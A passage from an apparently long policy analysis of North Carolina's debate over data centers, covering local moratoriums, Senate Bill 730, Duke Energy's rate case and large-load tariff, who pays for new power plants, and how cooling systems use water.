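Local pauses in North Carolina have tended to get longer as boards considered them, as Surry's did. Yadkin planned a hearing on a one-year pause, according to WFAE, but adopted a two-year pause. In June, Hillsborough staff brought their board a proposal to extend the town's pause from 60 days to a year, according to the town's *Agenda Abstract* (2026). Charlotte has also extended its 150-day pause.

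One explanation is that the early pauses were too short. Surry's staff were to have draft amendments ready by 15 June, about two weeks after the pause began. That is enough time for a planner to write setbacks and a noise limit, but not to visit a data center, question the power company and hold a hearing. Another explanation is political. Most people who come to these hearings want more time, and a board that has already agreed to a pause gives up little by extending it, particularly when no developer is waiting.

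McDowell County's board, by contrast, chose a six-month moratorium instead of the recommended year, according to The McDowell News' *Commissioners OK 6-month data center moratorium*.

AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* recommends pauses of at least 180 days to give officials time to notify residents and hear from them. Guilford's six months would just have met that minimum, but Greensboro's 120 days and Charlotte's original 150 fall short. Because the institute favors pauses, its minimum is some evidence that Guilford's proposal wasn't a token gesture. Six months would still be too short for Alamance's timetable, under which staff recommendations are due on day 240.

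The right length also depends on what a county can regulate. A county can set distances, noise limits and permit procedures, but it can't set electricity rates or decide whether Duke Energy builds a power plant. Two years of study might help the state with those questions but would be of little use to Guilford. For zoning rules alone, a year seems ample, and six months would probably be enough for a county that already has a draft.

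Longer pauses also carry more legal risk. The developer of a planned data center in Chatham County has sued over that county's one-year moratorium (Dixon, 2026, *Developer Fights NC County's Data Center Moratorium*). Laissle reported that Forsyth's proposal failed after the prospect of such challenges arose.

### Megawatts or floor area

Greensboro set its threshold in megawatts and Durham County in square feet. Floor area appears on any site plan, and a building inspector can check it. A megawatt figure comes from the developer or the utility, and it can rise later if the owner installs denser equipment in the same building. But megawatts are a much closer measure of what worries people, because the need for cooling and backup generators grows with electricity use.

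The Rural Hall proposal allows a rough conversion between the two thresholds. It would have had 1.3 million square feet of floor space and, by the campaign's figure, a demand of 250 megawatts, or about 19 megawatts per 100,000 square feet. At that density, a building just under Durham's threshold could draw nearly twice as much power as Greensboro's allows. The densest AI facilities would draw more, and an older data center of the same size might draw far less.

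Haw River Assembly, which wants Durham's threshold replaced, also warns that a developer could split a campus into several buildings, each just small enough to be exempt. Durham's deputy county manager wrote in his account of the vote that the pause applies "beyond 100,000 total square feet" (Jones, 2026, *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium*). Splitting a campus would avoid the pause only if "total" refers to each building rather than the whole site. In that case, a campus the size of Rural Hall's could be built as 14 exempt buildings.

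Lower thresholds leave less room for this. Groton, Connecticut, one of the AI Now Institute's examples, paused data centers above 5,000 square feet, a twentieth of Durham's threshold, and later banned those above 12,500. Greensboro's 10-megawatt threshold is a tenth of the one in House Bill 1189. It is low enough to cover even the 20-megawatt first phase planned in east Greensboro, unless that phase already had its approvals.

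Greensboro's December proposal would drop the threshold altogether. The city would no longer need to choose a cutoff, but it would still have to define "data center", or the pause could apply to a hospital's server room. Guilford's draft defines one as a facility "used primarily for" storing, processing and transmitting data. That would exclude a server room inside a hospital or office, whatever its size, while a small stand-alone data center would still need a permit.

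## The case for building under statewide rules instead

Business leaders and some Republican lawmakers see the spread of local pauses as a problem in itself. Carolina Journal has counted more than 30 local governments that have adopted one since February. Some opponents of pauses want the state to welcome data centers, while others want the companies to supply their own electricity. Senate Bill 730 would let large sites go ahead under new rules.

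Representatives David Willis of Union County and Jeff McNeely of Iredell County, both Republicans, argued against moratoriums in an April opinion piece in The News & Observer. McNeely's county includes Statesville, one of the proposed sites in the Yadkin watershed. The two legislators wrote that residents deserve answers about energy, water and noise, but that "if we don't build this infrastructure here, it gets built somewhere else," and Virginia or Georgia would collect the jobs and tax revenue. They also asked whether North Carolinians want the data from their phones and their children's school accounts stored in China.

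The warning about neighboring states is more convincing than the one about China. A company that can't build in Statesville might well build in Virginia and serve the same customers, but a halt in one state wouldn't by itself send American school records overseas. Lawmakers in 14 states were also considering temporary bans by June, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. If many of those bans pass, developers will have fewer places to go, and North Carolina will lose fewer projects by pausing.

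Delay matters to developers. Almost all data center companies say their main concern is how fast a project can get power, according to *Sales & Use Tax Exemptions for Data Centers* (2026), a memo from the North Carolina Office of the Governor to the governor's energy task force. A two-year halt would affect that timing, so Willis and McNeely are probably right that the state would lose some projects. It would lose fewer if many projects faced a two-year wait for power anyway.

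Gary Salamido, president of the North Carolina Chamber, a business association, is more concerned about uncertainty. He told Carolina Journal that companies look for "a clear, predictable path for investment" and that a moratorium "sends a message" to them even where it blocks no projects. He accepts that local governments should make land-use decisions, but says a patchwork of federal, state and local rules makes it harder to invest.

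The local record gives Salamido's complaint about a patchwork some support. Surry County extended its original 60-day pause to two years, so a developer who had waited it out would have faced a much longer delay. But a single statewide pause with a fixed end date could be more predictable than 30 local ones, at least if lawmakers didn't extend it. His complaint is an argument for uniform rules, which the state could adopt with or without a pause.

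NC Chamber's *Data Centers and North Carolina's Competitive Future* also makes a national security argument, comparing data centers to food, energy and weapons production, which the country has long considered important to keep within its borders. The Chamber asks for "clear expectations" and careful planning but doesn't endorse a particular bill. It thinks the state already has tools to make large customers cover their costs.

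### Power supplied by the data centers

Jon Sanders directs the Center for Food, Power, and Life at the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank in Raleigh. The foundation publishes Carolina Journal, which carried his comments and Salamido's in the same article. The article also quotes Rania Masri in favor of moratoriums, but most of it covers the views of moratorium critics.

Sanders expects local pauses to have little effect and thinks lawmakers should focus on electricity. He would allow large users to "build, bring, or buy their own power." A company might, for example, build a gas plant beside its servers or pay another firm to add the capacity it needs. If demand for AI fell, the company and its lenders would be left with the idle plant. Under the usual arrangement, Duke Energy builds the plant, and its other customers could end up paying for it.

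The idea has support beyond the foundation. The Trump administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge uses the same three verbs, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice. Governor Josh Stein, a Democrat, has called for a program that lets data centers choose and pay for their own generation. But Sanders' proposal would not address residents' objections to noise and the loss of farmland, and a company that built gas turbines on its site would increase air pollution for its neighbors.

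### The data center industry and Duke Energy

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, objects to some of the proposed rules as well as to pauses. WFDD's *Gov. Stein proposes phasing out North Carolina's tax incentives for data centers* (2026) quotes its state policy director, Khara Boender, as saying that pausing or ending the incentives would signal to companies that North Carolina is "closed for business." She also said the discussion alone was already creating uncertainty for planned projects.

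Duke Energy has been more careful, taking no public position on Senate Bill 730 before the House voted. A spokesperson said only that the company would keep working with policymakers to hold rates "as low as possible" (Skibell, *North Carolina Legislature tests governor with data center bill*, E&E News, 2026).

Duke has said much more about the cost of data centers. In an article that the Chamber lists among its resources, the company promises that data center growth will save customers billions of dollars. Duke joined the federal pledge in July. In October it agreed with data center developers on a special rate meant to make large users pay many of the costs of serving them, according to Turner (2026) in *NC Attorney General Jackson calls Duke Energy's data center tariff 'massive step*. NC WARN says Duke's claim to have protected other customers is false.

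### Senate Bill 730

The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill 29–18 in 2025, according to NC Political News' *Ratepayer Protection Act would add rules for data centers*. House Republicans Matthew Winslow of Franklin County and Dean Arp of Union County rewrote it in May 2026. The House approved the bill, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), on 3 June.

The rules would apply to data centers with a peak monthly demand of 100 megawatts or more, the same threshold as in House Bill 1189. But they would count a campus or a group of interconnected facilities as one data center, so a developer could not avoid the rules by splitting a campus into smaller buildings.

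The bill deals less well with sites that grow in stages. A developer could expand an approved site without a new assessment as long as the expansion added less than 100 megawatts. A campus could apparently open at 90 megawatts and grow to 180 without ever going through the assessment. The east Greensboro project could similarly avoid it by adding capacity in steps.

A local government would have to obtain a study of the site's sound at homes and schools within 500 feet of the property line before approving a rezoning, special use permit or building permit. Because the requirement covers building permits, it would apply in the Forsyth County districts that allow data centers by right.

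The bill sets no noise limit, however. Officials would compare the study with their own noise ordinance, "if any," so a county without one would have no standard to apply. Guilford's draft rules are stricter, with a 60-decibel limit.

Local governments could also choose to require studies of water, air quality, heat, farmland, forests, parks and historic sites, but a small county that wanted to attract a project might not ask for them.

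The Department of Environmental Quality would write water standards, which would have to prohibit cooling systems that rely mainly on evaporation. The department could require closed-loop cooling or reclaimed water where supplies are a concern.

An earlier draft of the bill required closed-loop cooling everywhere. The sponsors softened that requirement on the House floor, a day after a Data Center Coalition lobbyist objected in committee, according to WHQR's *NC House passes data center regulation, pro-nuclear power bill* (2026). But a separate section still requires every applicant to attest that the site will use "a closed-loop water or a liquid cooling system." If this version became law, developers and the department could disagree about whether closed-loop cooling was mandatory.

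Under the proposed statewide rules, no government or utility could use eminent domain, the power to force a sale of private land, to acquire a data center site. The governments, citizens and companies of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia could not buy data centers or the land under them, with exceptions for resident aliens and small shareholdings. Those that already own such property could keep it but would have to register with the state.

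The bill sets no minimum distance between a data center and a home, and its section on local approvals leaves "existing local zoning authority" intact. Rural Hall's neighbors would still have depended on the Forsyth commissioners, and developers would face different zoning rules in every county. The bill would give Salamido a statewide minimum but not the uniformity he seems to want.

Counties and cities could no longer offer economic incentives for large data centers. Arp's reason was that a data center can affect electricity rates far beyond the county or city that recruited it, a concern that supporters of a statewide pause share.

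Representative Ray Jeffers asked in committee whether the bill would hinder the Microsoft project that Person County wants (George, 2026, *North Carolina House committee advances bill targeting data center impacts*). The county already has Duke power plants and the transmission lines between them, so it may appeal to developers even without a tax break.

**Electricity contracts.** Each data center would sign a contract with its utility that includes minimum payments and further protections for other customers. The utility would have to file the contract with the Utilities Commission within 30 days.

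**Coal and nuclear power.** The second half of the bill would change energy policy for the whole state. The Utilities Commission could not let a utility retire a baseload plant, or any plant above 100 megawatts that can run on demand, until the commission had approved construction of a nuclear plant of at least 1,000 megawatts. That would protect gas plants as well as coal plants.

Arp defended this clause by citing the blackouts of Christmas Eve 2022, when Duke cut power to about half a million customers during a winter storm. He told the House that dependable plants should stay open until clean baseload generation "is ready to replace" them. Opponents replied that a reactor could take more than a decade. Duke has estimated that the fastest option, at a site in South Carolina, would take 10 to 13 years.

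Both sides overstated what the clause would do. It requires a construction certificate, not a working reactor. Duke hopes to have such certificates for some plants as early as 2028, according to Skibell, and its first planned coal retirement is in 2031. If Duke met that schedule with a large enough reactor, the clause would not delay any coal retirements. But coal plants could then close years before the reactor produced any power, which is the gap Arp said he wanted to prevent. The clause would have its greatest effect if Duke got its certificate late or decided a large reactor was too expensive.

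The bill also orders a study, due in May 2027, of how the state's 2050 carbon neutrality goal affects electricity bills. The researchers would recommend ways to protect other customers from the costs of large users and consider whether those users should have to generate part of their own power. The bill would therefore require a study of Sanders' proposal without enacting it.

### The House vote and the Senate's inaction

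The House passed the bill 69–44 on 3 June, largely along party lines. Two Democrats voted for it, Pricey Harrison of Guilford County and Shelly Willingham of Edgecombe County. So did Nasif Majeed and Carla Cunningham of Mecklenburg County, who had recently switched from Democratic to unaffiliated.

Most Democrats who opposed the bill objected to its energy half. Maria Cervania of Wake County moved to split the bill so that members could vote on data centers separately, but Republicans defeated the motion. Brandon Lofton of Mecklenburg County proposed repaying customers for the added cost of keeping old plants open, and Republicans set that aside too. Robert Reives, the Democratic leader, said he wished the House could pass a clean data center bill "unanimously" (Zhu, 2026, *NC House advances bill to regulate data centers, require more nuclear power*).

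Harrison called the bill "a good first step." She is also a primary sponsor of House Bill 1189, so at least one lawmaker supports both a statewide moratorium and statewide rules. One of her concerns was that the May draft would have placed the study of the carbon goal under a legislative administrator. The version the House passed gives the study to the North Carolina Collaboratory, as she preferred.

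The bill then returned to the Senate. Phil Berger, the Senate leader, told reporters on the day of the House vote that he was unfamiliar with its details. When Carolina Journal reported on the bill in the summer, it had been in the Senate Rules Committee since 8 June. The deadlines for the water standards (1 September) and the carbon study contract (1 November) have since passed, so senators would have to change the dates to revive the bill.

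The energy half will likely be harder to pass than the data center half once Democrats take over the House in January. Before the June vote, the House unanimously adopted Arp's amendment on water standards and the definition of a data center.

### Too weak or too strict

The Center for Progressive Reform calls the bill a "step sideways." It objects that most of the environmental studies are optional, that the state's tax incentives would remain, and that lawmakers treat closed-loop cooling as if it solved the water problem.

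Other environmental groups liked the first half of the bill. Drew Ball of the Natural Resources Defense Council also called it a "good first step" in the group's *North Carolina Data Center Reforms Tied to More Fossil Fuels*, but said favoring coal and nuclear power would shortchange ratepayers. Will Scott of the Environmental Defense Fund made a similar objection. Removing the coal and nuclear clause would address these groups' main complaint, but it would not satisfy opponents who want no data centers at all.

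In ABC11's *NC bill would require data centers to pay for grid upgrades* (2026), Anita Moore of the Haw River Assembly said that North Carolina doesn't require a permit to withdraw water from a river. She also wants rules on where data centers send their used cooling water and on the chemicals in it. The bill requires the department to protect surface water and groundwater, so the department's standards might cover some of these concerns, but the bill doesn't require a limit on withdrawals.

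The industry's objections were nearly the reverse. The Data Center Coalition opposed the ban on local incentives, the cooling requirement and the required contract terms, according to WFAE's *NC House advances bill addressing data center development, mandating new nuclear plant* (2026). It won a partial concession on cooling. The coalition may find the contract terms hardest to oppose publicly, because the large technology companies have already pledged to cover their own costs.

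Manufacturers worried that a factory with enough computing equipment might count as a data center. Arp's amendment seems to have dealt with this, since the bill now excludes equipment that only supports a business whose main activity is something else.

### Governor Stein's position

NC WARN's advertisement against Stein now features his enthusiasm in 2025 for Amazon's Richmond County project. Heilman says Stein has since "retreated" from praising data centers in public. In January 2026, Stein joined federal officials in pressing data centers to cover the cost of their electricity, according to WUNC's *Gov. Stein joins federal officials to pressure data centers to pay* (2026).

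Stein created the North Carolina Energy Policy Task Force by executive order to study rising power demand and the cost of electricity. Its interim recommendations include exploring special rates for large users, ways for them to bring their own capacity, and reporting of their energy and water use. In April he asked lawmakers to reconsider the tax exemptions, and by June his office was discussing a plan to end them by 2033. He wrote that "we can welcome innovation" without having taxpayers fund the industry "in perpetuity."

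Senate Bill 730 put Governor Josh Stein in an awkward position because its data center rules resemble measures he had urged on the task force, but he has also defended the state's climate goals. In 2025 he vetoed the repeal of the 2030 target for cutting carbon emissions, and the legislature overrode the veto. His spokesperson told E&E News in May that he was reviewing the bill and that data centers "must pay their own way," but declined to discuss the provisions on coal and the 2050 goal.

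When Duke joined the federal pledge on 23 July, Stein said that a promise wasn't enough. He called for a "legally binding" rate that charges data centers their full cost, and for the program that would let them choose their own generation (Zhu, 2026, *Stein, Jackson say NC regulators need to hold Duke Energy to federal*). The Utilities Commission could act on both while data centers continue to connect to the grid.

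NC WARN (2026) had already asked Governor Stein for a moratorium in a June letter that thanked him for opposing the tax exemption on data centers' electricity. NC WARN said the Utilities Commission's Public Staff had also called for one. If so, the Public Staff, which represents utility customers on the state's behalf, has gone further than the governor.

Stein does not appear to have replied publicly to the calls for a freeze from NC WARN or the speakers in Chatham County. His proposals so far would let data centers come to North Carolina on stricter terms, which puts him closer to the sponsors of Senate Bill 730 than to the groups asking him for a moratorium. He differs from those sponsors mainly on coal and the state's climate goals.

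## Who pays for the electricity

Supporters of a pause, Duke Energy and the sponsors of Senate Bill 730 all say households shouldn't pay for the electricity data centers use. They disagree about whether households will end up paying anyway, which depends on how regulators turn a utility's costs into bills.

### How a data center changes other people's bills

Most of Duke's customers can't buy power from anyone else, so the Utilities Commission sets the company's rates. The commission decides which of Duke's costs for building power plants and lines were reasonable, then adds a profit for shareholders, called the return on equity. It divides the total among classes of customers, such as households, shops and factories, largely according to how much electricity each class uses and how much it needs at the busiest hours. Each class's price is its share of the total divided by the amount of electricity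 it will probably buy.

A data center adds to a utility's costs, but it also buys a lot of electricity, so the utility can spread its costs over more sales. A 300-megawatt site running at 80 percent of capacity would use about 2.1 million megawatt-hours a year (300 × 0.8 × 8,760 hours). That is about as much as 175,000 households would use at 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month (12 megawatt-hours a year), the usage assumed in Duke's bill estimates in EconoTimes' *North Carolina Approves Duke Rate Hikes, Revises Data Center Tariff* (2026).

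UNC Media Hub's *North Carolina's data center boom is reshaping the state's energy environment* gives a figure of 30,000 homes for a site this size, which is far too low. The ratio in WSOC TV's *Data center companies agree with Duke Energy and customer advocates* (2026) would make it about 192,000 homes.

Suppose a utility sells 20 million megawatt-hours a year and spends $1.6 billion a year on plants and lines, or $80 per megawatt-hour. (These are round numbers for illustration, not Duke's, and they leave out fuel.) To serve the 300-megawatt data center, the utility builds a plant and lines that cost another $150 million a year. A household using 12 megawatt-hours could then see any of these results:

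| Outcome | Data center pays per year | Cost per MWh for everyone else | Household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center and no new plant | Nothing | $80.00 | No change |
| It arrives and pays the same price as everyone else | $166 million | $79.19 | $10 lower |
| It arrives but pays only $60 per MWh | $126 million | $81.20 | $14 higher |
| It never comes | Nothing | $87.50 | $90 higher |
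| It signs a contract, uses no power and pays 75% of the full-price bill | $125 million | $81.25 | $15 higher |

When the data center pays full price, other customers' bills fall because it pays $166 million and adds $150 million in costs. If the plant and lines cost more than about $168 million a year, other customers would pay more even if the data center ran as planned.

Other customers could lose much more than they could gain. They gain only the difference between what the data center pays and what it costs to serve, but if it never comes, they owe the whole cost of the plant. If the data center left after ten years without paying an exit fee, the extra $90 a year would start then and last until other customers needed the power or the utility had finished paying for the plant.

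Household bills also depend on how costs are divided among customer classes. Large customers often pay less per megawatt-hour than households, partly because they don't use neighborhood lines. If that discount is too large, other customers cover the difference, as they do on a larger scale when a customer the utility planned for isn't there to pay.

Households can also start paying before a plant produces any power. UNC Media Hub explains that a 2025 law, Senate Bill 266, lets utilities add the costs of unfinished plants to rates every year. Previously, the commission could allow this only if it served the public interest and the utility's financial stability required it. In South Carolina, charges for an abandoned nuclear project still made up 5.6 percent of Dominion Energy customers' bills in 2024.

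### Duke's forecast and its new plants

Duke's 2025 resource plan forecasts that electricity use in the Carolinas will grow by about 80 million megawatt-hours over the next 15 years, after growing by about 10 million over the previous 15. Data centers account for more than 85 percent of the forecast increase, according to UNC Media Hub. Their share is as much electricity as at least 32 of the 300-megawatt sites in the example would use.

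The forecast is very uncertain. The state energy task force's interim report, published by the North Carolina Governor's Office, gives Duke's range for total growth over the 15 years as 16 to 60 percent. If Duke builds for the high end and growth is at the low end, its customers will be in the situation shown in the table's fourth row. Since the plan came out, Duke has raised its forecast of large customers' demand in 2035 from 6 to 8 gigawatts, according to Canary Media's *Duke Energy proposes special rules for data centers in North Carolina*.

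Duke said on 5 November that signed agreements covered 7.8 gigawatts, about half of the 15.4 gigawatts in its late-stage pipeline, EconoTimes reported. The pipeline includes factories as well as data centers, and Duke also has customers outside the Carolinas, so the figure doesn't show how certain the Carolinas forecast is.

Developers commonly pitch the same project in several places. Nick Jimenez, an attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center, told UNC Media Hub that utilities have a good method for screening out the duplicates, but that overbuilding is still a serious risk.

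The commission approved much of what Duke wanted to build on 16 November. By its own summary, the North Carolina Utilities Commission (2026) endorsed these additions:

- about 2,730 megawatts of combined-cycle gas plants, which are efficient enough to run most of the time, and 1,111 megawatts of simpler gas turbines for busy hours, between 2030 and 2033
- up to 2,300 megawatts of solar power between 2032 and 2034
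- up to 2,700 megawatts of batteries, which would double the planned total to 5,400 megawatts by 2034

It also kept some coal units open longer and extended permission to spend up to $440 million on developing new reactors, but did not approve any. The new gas plants are in addition to five the commission approved in earlier plans, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *NC Regulators Bless Duke's Gas-Heavy Plan; Good News for M-U Gas* (2026). A day after the order, the commission issued a permit for two 425-megawatt turbines at Duke's Buck site in Rowan County, which includes Salisbury.

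In September the commission refused Duke Energy's request for a gas turbine project because of its "staggering" cost and uncertain need, as DiGangi (2026) reported in *North Carolina regulators deny Duke Energy gas turbine request over 'staggering' cost*. The commission cited Duke's federal pledge on data center costs and found that Duke had not shown to what extent the project was meant to serve data centers.

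The problem of separating data centers' costs from everyone else's will come up again. A power line from a substation to a single campus clearly serves that campus, but a large gas plant supplies the whole grid. If nobody can tell how much of the plant is for data centers, regulators can't easily make data centers pay for it.

### The 2026 rate case

Duke has two utilities in North Carolina. Duke Energy Carolinas serves Charlotte and most of the Piedmont, and Duke Energy Progress serves Raleigh and much of the east. Both asked for large rate increases over 2027 and 2028, and the commission approved much smaller ones on 16 November. The new rates take effect on 1 January 2027.

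| | Duke Energy Carolinas | Duke Energy Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Requested over two years | About $1,002 million | $947.2 million |
| Approved | $496 million | $338 million |
| Average increase per year | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Household using 1,000 kWh a month, 2027 | $6.53 more a month | $9.62 more a month |
| The same household, 2028 | A further $4.66 a month | A further $5.89 a month |

The approved amounts and bill increases are Duke's estimates, as reported by EconoTimes. The request for Duke Energy Carolinas comes from edgar.tools' summary of the company's securities filing. S&P Global's *Public Staff supports less than half of rate hike by Duke Energy* (2026) gives the request for Duke Energy Progress. The Public Staff, which represents customers, had recommended $382.3 million for that utility, more than the increase that was approved.

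*Duke Energy rates are going up next year* (Turner, 2026) described the 3.7 percent as the average increase for residential customers over two years. The figure seems to be a yearly average for all Duke Energy Carolinas customers, because the filing summary gives 7.4 percent for the two years combined.

Most of the reduction came before the commission ruled. In June, Duke Energy Carolinas cut its requested rate increase from about 15 percent over two years to about 9.3 percent (Wagner, *Duke Energy takes rare step of lowering a rate request*, 2026). A July settlement reduced the rise in residential bills from 18 percent to 9.5 percent over two years (Port City Daily, *Duke Energy-stakeholder agreement pares down residential rate increase to 9.5%*, 2026).

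If the final orders kept that residential figure, household bills will rise faster than the overall average. The advocacy groups that opposed the increases complained that the orders make households pay too much of the cost of the grid. Rawe, in *Duke Energy's N.C. Customers to See Rate Increase*, also reported their warning that 87,000 customers' bills would rise by $52 on 1 January without an assistance program that will probably end. Turner (2026), in *NC regulators approve new rates for data centers in rate hike plan*, found that some of the most vulnerable customers would face larger increases than others.

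Duke attributed the increase to investment in the grid and power plants, including about $3.8 billion in the plan for Duke Energy Carolinas. It also wanted a higher return, after making $4.9 billion in profit in 2025, as Turner (2026) reported in *Duke Energy made $4.9 billion in profits last year*. The commission set the return on equity at 9.8 percent. The groups had asked for 9.1 percent, which they estimated could have saved customers up to $280 million.

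### Whether data centers have already raised rates

Fuel prices and the construction of fossil fuel plants and pipelines explain most of the recent electricity rate increases in North Carolina, according to Inside Climate News' *A New N.C. Ratepayer Bill Puts the Brakes on Data Centers*. Duke Energy recovers fuel costs through a separate charge, and in April it sought another $800 million. The company said extreme cold in late January and early February had forced it to buy power from other utilities (Duke Energy, 2026). It planned to start charging customers for these costs in June.

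Governor Stein partly blamed Senate Bill 266, which he had vetoed. In *Governor Stein Reacts to Duke Energy Efforts to Charge Ratepayers* (2026), a statement from the North Carolina Governor's Office, he said the law shifted costs "from large industrial users onto the backs of regular people." The Public Staff estimated the shift in fuel costs at $24.8 million a year or more, according to UNC Media Hub. The $24.8 million is only about 3 percent of the $800 million. The shift benefits all kinds of large customers, including factories that have been in the state for decades.

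None of these figures isolates the effect of data centers. Some of the new construction is for data centers, so they may contribute to the costs attributed to construction. A cold winter also costs more when the grid has more customers to serve. Separating these effects would require recalculating Duke's costs and sales without the data centers, or comparing utilities with similar fuel costs and weather but different amounts of data center growth.

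Duke's staff told the commission in October 2025 that data centers would push rates down by spreading costs over more electricity. The Data Center Coalition (DCC) made the same argument in written comments, but Duke's staff did not expect this benefit for 15 years. "Rates will go up regardless," said Michael Quinto, who directs the company's planning analytics.

This makes it harder to take comfort in Duke's promise that data center growth will save customers billions of dollars. The promise may be true over the life of the plants, but many people paying the bills in 2030 will have moved or died before the savings arrive. The savings also depend on the data centers staying for more than 15 years, the minimum contract that Duke asks of its largest customers.

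### New contract terms for large customers

In October 2025, the commission held a two-day conference on large customers. Duke argued that its usual methods still worked, and the coalition agreed that the state didn't need a new tariff (a published set of prices and terms) right away. Dustin Metz, a Public Staff engineer, wanted one soon, because otherwise "we're playing catch up."

Duke was already asking large customers for deposits, minimum payments and termination fees, according to *Developments on How Duke Energy Integrates Data Centers*, an article by the law firm Nelson Mullins. Duke also required them to accept service interruptions. But it negotiated these deals one at a time and kept them confidential, so the public couldn't tell how well they protected other customers.

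Duke changed its position in late June 2026 and proposed a tariff. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) says it had won Duke's support for a separate, faster proceeding on the subject. In July, Attorney General Jeff Jackson asked Duke to repeat its federal pledge "to the Utilities Commission, in writing, where it can be enforced," according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Gov Stein AG Jackson Will Hold Duke Energy*. Duke reached the October settlement with data center companies and customer advocates, and the commission approved a revised tariff along with the new rates in November.

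The tariff applies to data centers with a demand above 50 megawatts. Its main terms, as EconoTimes described them, are:

- a contract of at least 15 years for sites above 100 megawatts
- a minimum bill for 75 percent of the demand the customer contracted for, whether or not it uses that much
- a contribution to the cost of any equipment that serves only that customer
- letters of credit (a bank's promise to pay) for upgrades to transmission lines
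- security for a "stranded-generation" charge, which the customer might owe when its contract ends if it leaves Duke with a plant nobody needs

A 300-megawatt site would pay for at least 225 megawatts. If it ran at 80 percent of capacity, it would already pay for more than that, so the minimum would matter only if the site opened late, stayed smaller than planned or closed. The minimum would not apply to a developer who never signed a contract.

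A critic quoted in Latitude Media's *Duke Energy's light-touch large load tariff could be a problem* compared Duke's proposal unfavorably with Dominion's terms in Virginia. Dominion charges for at least 85 percent of contracted demand for power lines and 60 percent for power plants. It also requires collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, or $450 million for a 300-megawatt site. But Duke's 75 percent minimum is higher than Dominion's for power plants, which are the larger risk if a data center never comes.

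The same critic objected that Duke had not put data centers in a separate rate class. When regulators set rates, they will therefore combine data centers' costs with those of factories and other large users. A factory could pay for a power plant built to serve a data center, even if households were fully protected.

The commission has not yet decided how to assign some transmission costs or how to calculate the stranded-generation charge, which is the main protection against a customer leaving early. Rawe reports that a stakeholder process will address whether data centers pay their fair share of the upgrades and plants they require.

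Federal regulators also oversee transmission. In October the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved rules for large customers that use Duke Energy Carolinas' lines, despite concerns that costs would shift to others (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*). Commissioner David Rosner called the new protections "meaningful, if imperfect."

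Data centers could avoid some of these costs by using less power at the busiest hours. A utility has to build enough capacity for those hours, which for Duke Energy often fall on very cold winter mornings. UNC Media Hub cites a Duke University study that found cutting large users' consumption by 0.5 percent could free nearly 100 gigawatts across the country. Data centers could also pay for their own generation. But in November the commission again put off a tariff that would let technology companies build their own renewable power, according to Canary Media's *North Carolina utility regulators punt on clean transition tariff*.

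### What Senate Bill 730 would add

Representative Matthew Winslow, co-chair of the House Energy and Public Utilities committee, said the bill would make sure data centers "pay for themselves," ABC11 reported. The bill's wording is less absolute. Contracts would have to protect other customers from the costs of serving a data center, and prevent those customers from subsidizing it "to the maximum extent reasonably feasible."

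The version the House passed, which the North Carolina General Assembly has published, would require four protections in each contract. A minimum bill would recover the added cost of serving the data center, or of preparing to serve it. The contract would have to last long enough to recover all of that cost. It would also need credit terms in case the customer defaulted and termination terms in case it left.

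These terms would move much of the risk from other customers to the data center and its lenders. In the worked example, a data center contracted to pay the plant's full $150 million a year would leave other customers' bills unchanged even if it used no power. The phrase "preparing to serve" is useful because utilities spend heavily before a data center opens.

But the bill sets no minimum percentage, contract length or amount of collateral. The commission has now set some of these terms, and for sites as small as 50 megawatts, half the bill's minimum. If lawmakers revived the bill in 2027, its main effect on costs would be to put the principle into law, so that a later commission couldn't abandon it.

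The bill would also require Duke to report how much power each data center had contracted for and how much it used over the previous three years. If sites regularly used only half of what they had contracted for, the commission would have good reason to doubt the next forecast. A utility or data center could ask to keep its contract confidential, but the Public Staff could still read it.

Some costs would remain uncovered:

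- **Existing contracts.** The new terms would apply only to agreements signed after the bill became law, so they would miss the ones Duke has already signed.
- **Shared plants.** The bill has no method for deciding how much of a plant that serves the whole grid is a data center's "incremental" cost.
- **Unfinished plants.** Duke could still charge customers during construction, as the Center for Progressive Reform points out.
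- **Fuel.** If data centers increase the demand for natural gas and its price rises, everyone's fuel charge goes up. The contract terms don't clearly count this as a cost of serving the data center.

The bill would order a study of, among other topics, "appropriate terms for a large load tariff." The commission has since approved such a tariff, so a revised bill could instead order a study of whether it works.

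### What a two-year pause would do to bills

A pause would not change the increases for 2027 and 2028, which the commission has already approved. In its settlement, Duke Energy Carolinas agreed to consider waiting until at least November 2028 to file its next rate case. A two-year pause that began in mid-2027 could therefore be almost over before the commission set new base rates, though fuel charges would keep changing in the meantime.

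A pause also wouldn't cancel the four gas turbines that Duke had under construction in North Carolina in February, all due to start running within three years. If it delayed the data centers that were going to use their power, other customers could pay more for a while, because Duke would have the same costs and fewer sales. Minimum payments might cover some of the gap, but a developer that couldn't build because of a state law might argue that it didn't owe them.

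The savings would come from plants that Duke hasn't started. Duke must submit its next resource plan in the fall of 2027, and most of the gas plants in the current one would open between 2030 and 2033. If lawmakers passed a pause by then, the commission could ask Duke to plan for less demand and drop some of those plants. This would work only if developers canceled projects or moved them outside the area Duke serves. Duke would need the same plants a little later if developers waited two years, and it might need them anyway if projects moved to its territory in South Carolina.

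A pause would probably cost customers little in lost savings, since Duke itself doesn't expect data centers to lower rates until 15 years from now. It would also give the commission time to finish the stranded-generation charge before more developers sign contracts. But the commission could get much of that benefit by delaying new power contracts until it has set the charge, without halting construction. AEP Ohio did something similar when it halted new grid connections.

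## Effects on water, air and noise

A data center's cooling equipment uses most of the site's water and makes much of the noise its neighbors hear. Air pollution comes mainly from burning fuel for electricity, either at the site or at a power plant that may be hundreds of miles away.

### How cooling uses water

Evaporative cooling works much like sweating. Pumps carry warm water to a cooling tower, where fans blow air through it and some evaporates, taking heat away. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so operators regularly drain some and add fresh water. A site therefore takes in more water than it evaporates.

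Closed-loop cooling circulates the same water or fluid between the servers and outdoor equipment, such as a radiator with fans, and loses very little. Evaporation can cool the fluid below the outside air temperature, but a radiator can't, so on a hot afternoon a site that doesn't evaporate water may have to run chillers, large refrigeration machines that use a lot of electricity. In the City of Charlotte's *Data Centers Update* (2026), staff told a council committee in August that designs that use less energy tend to use more water, and vice versa.

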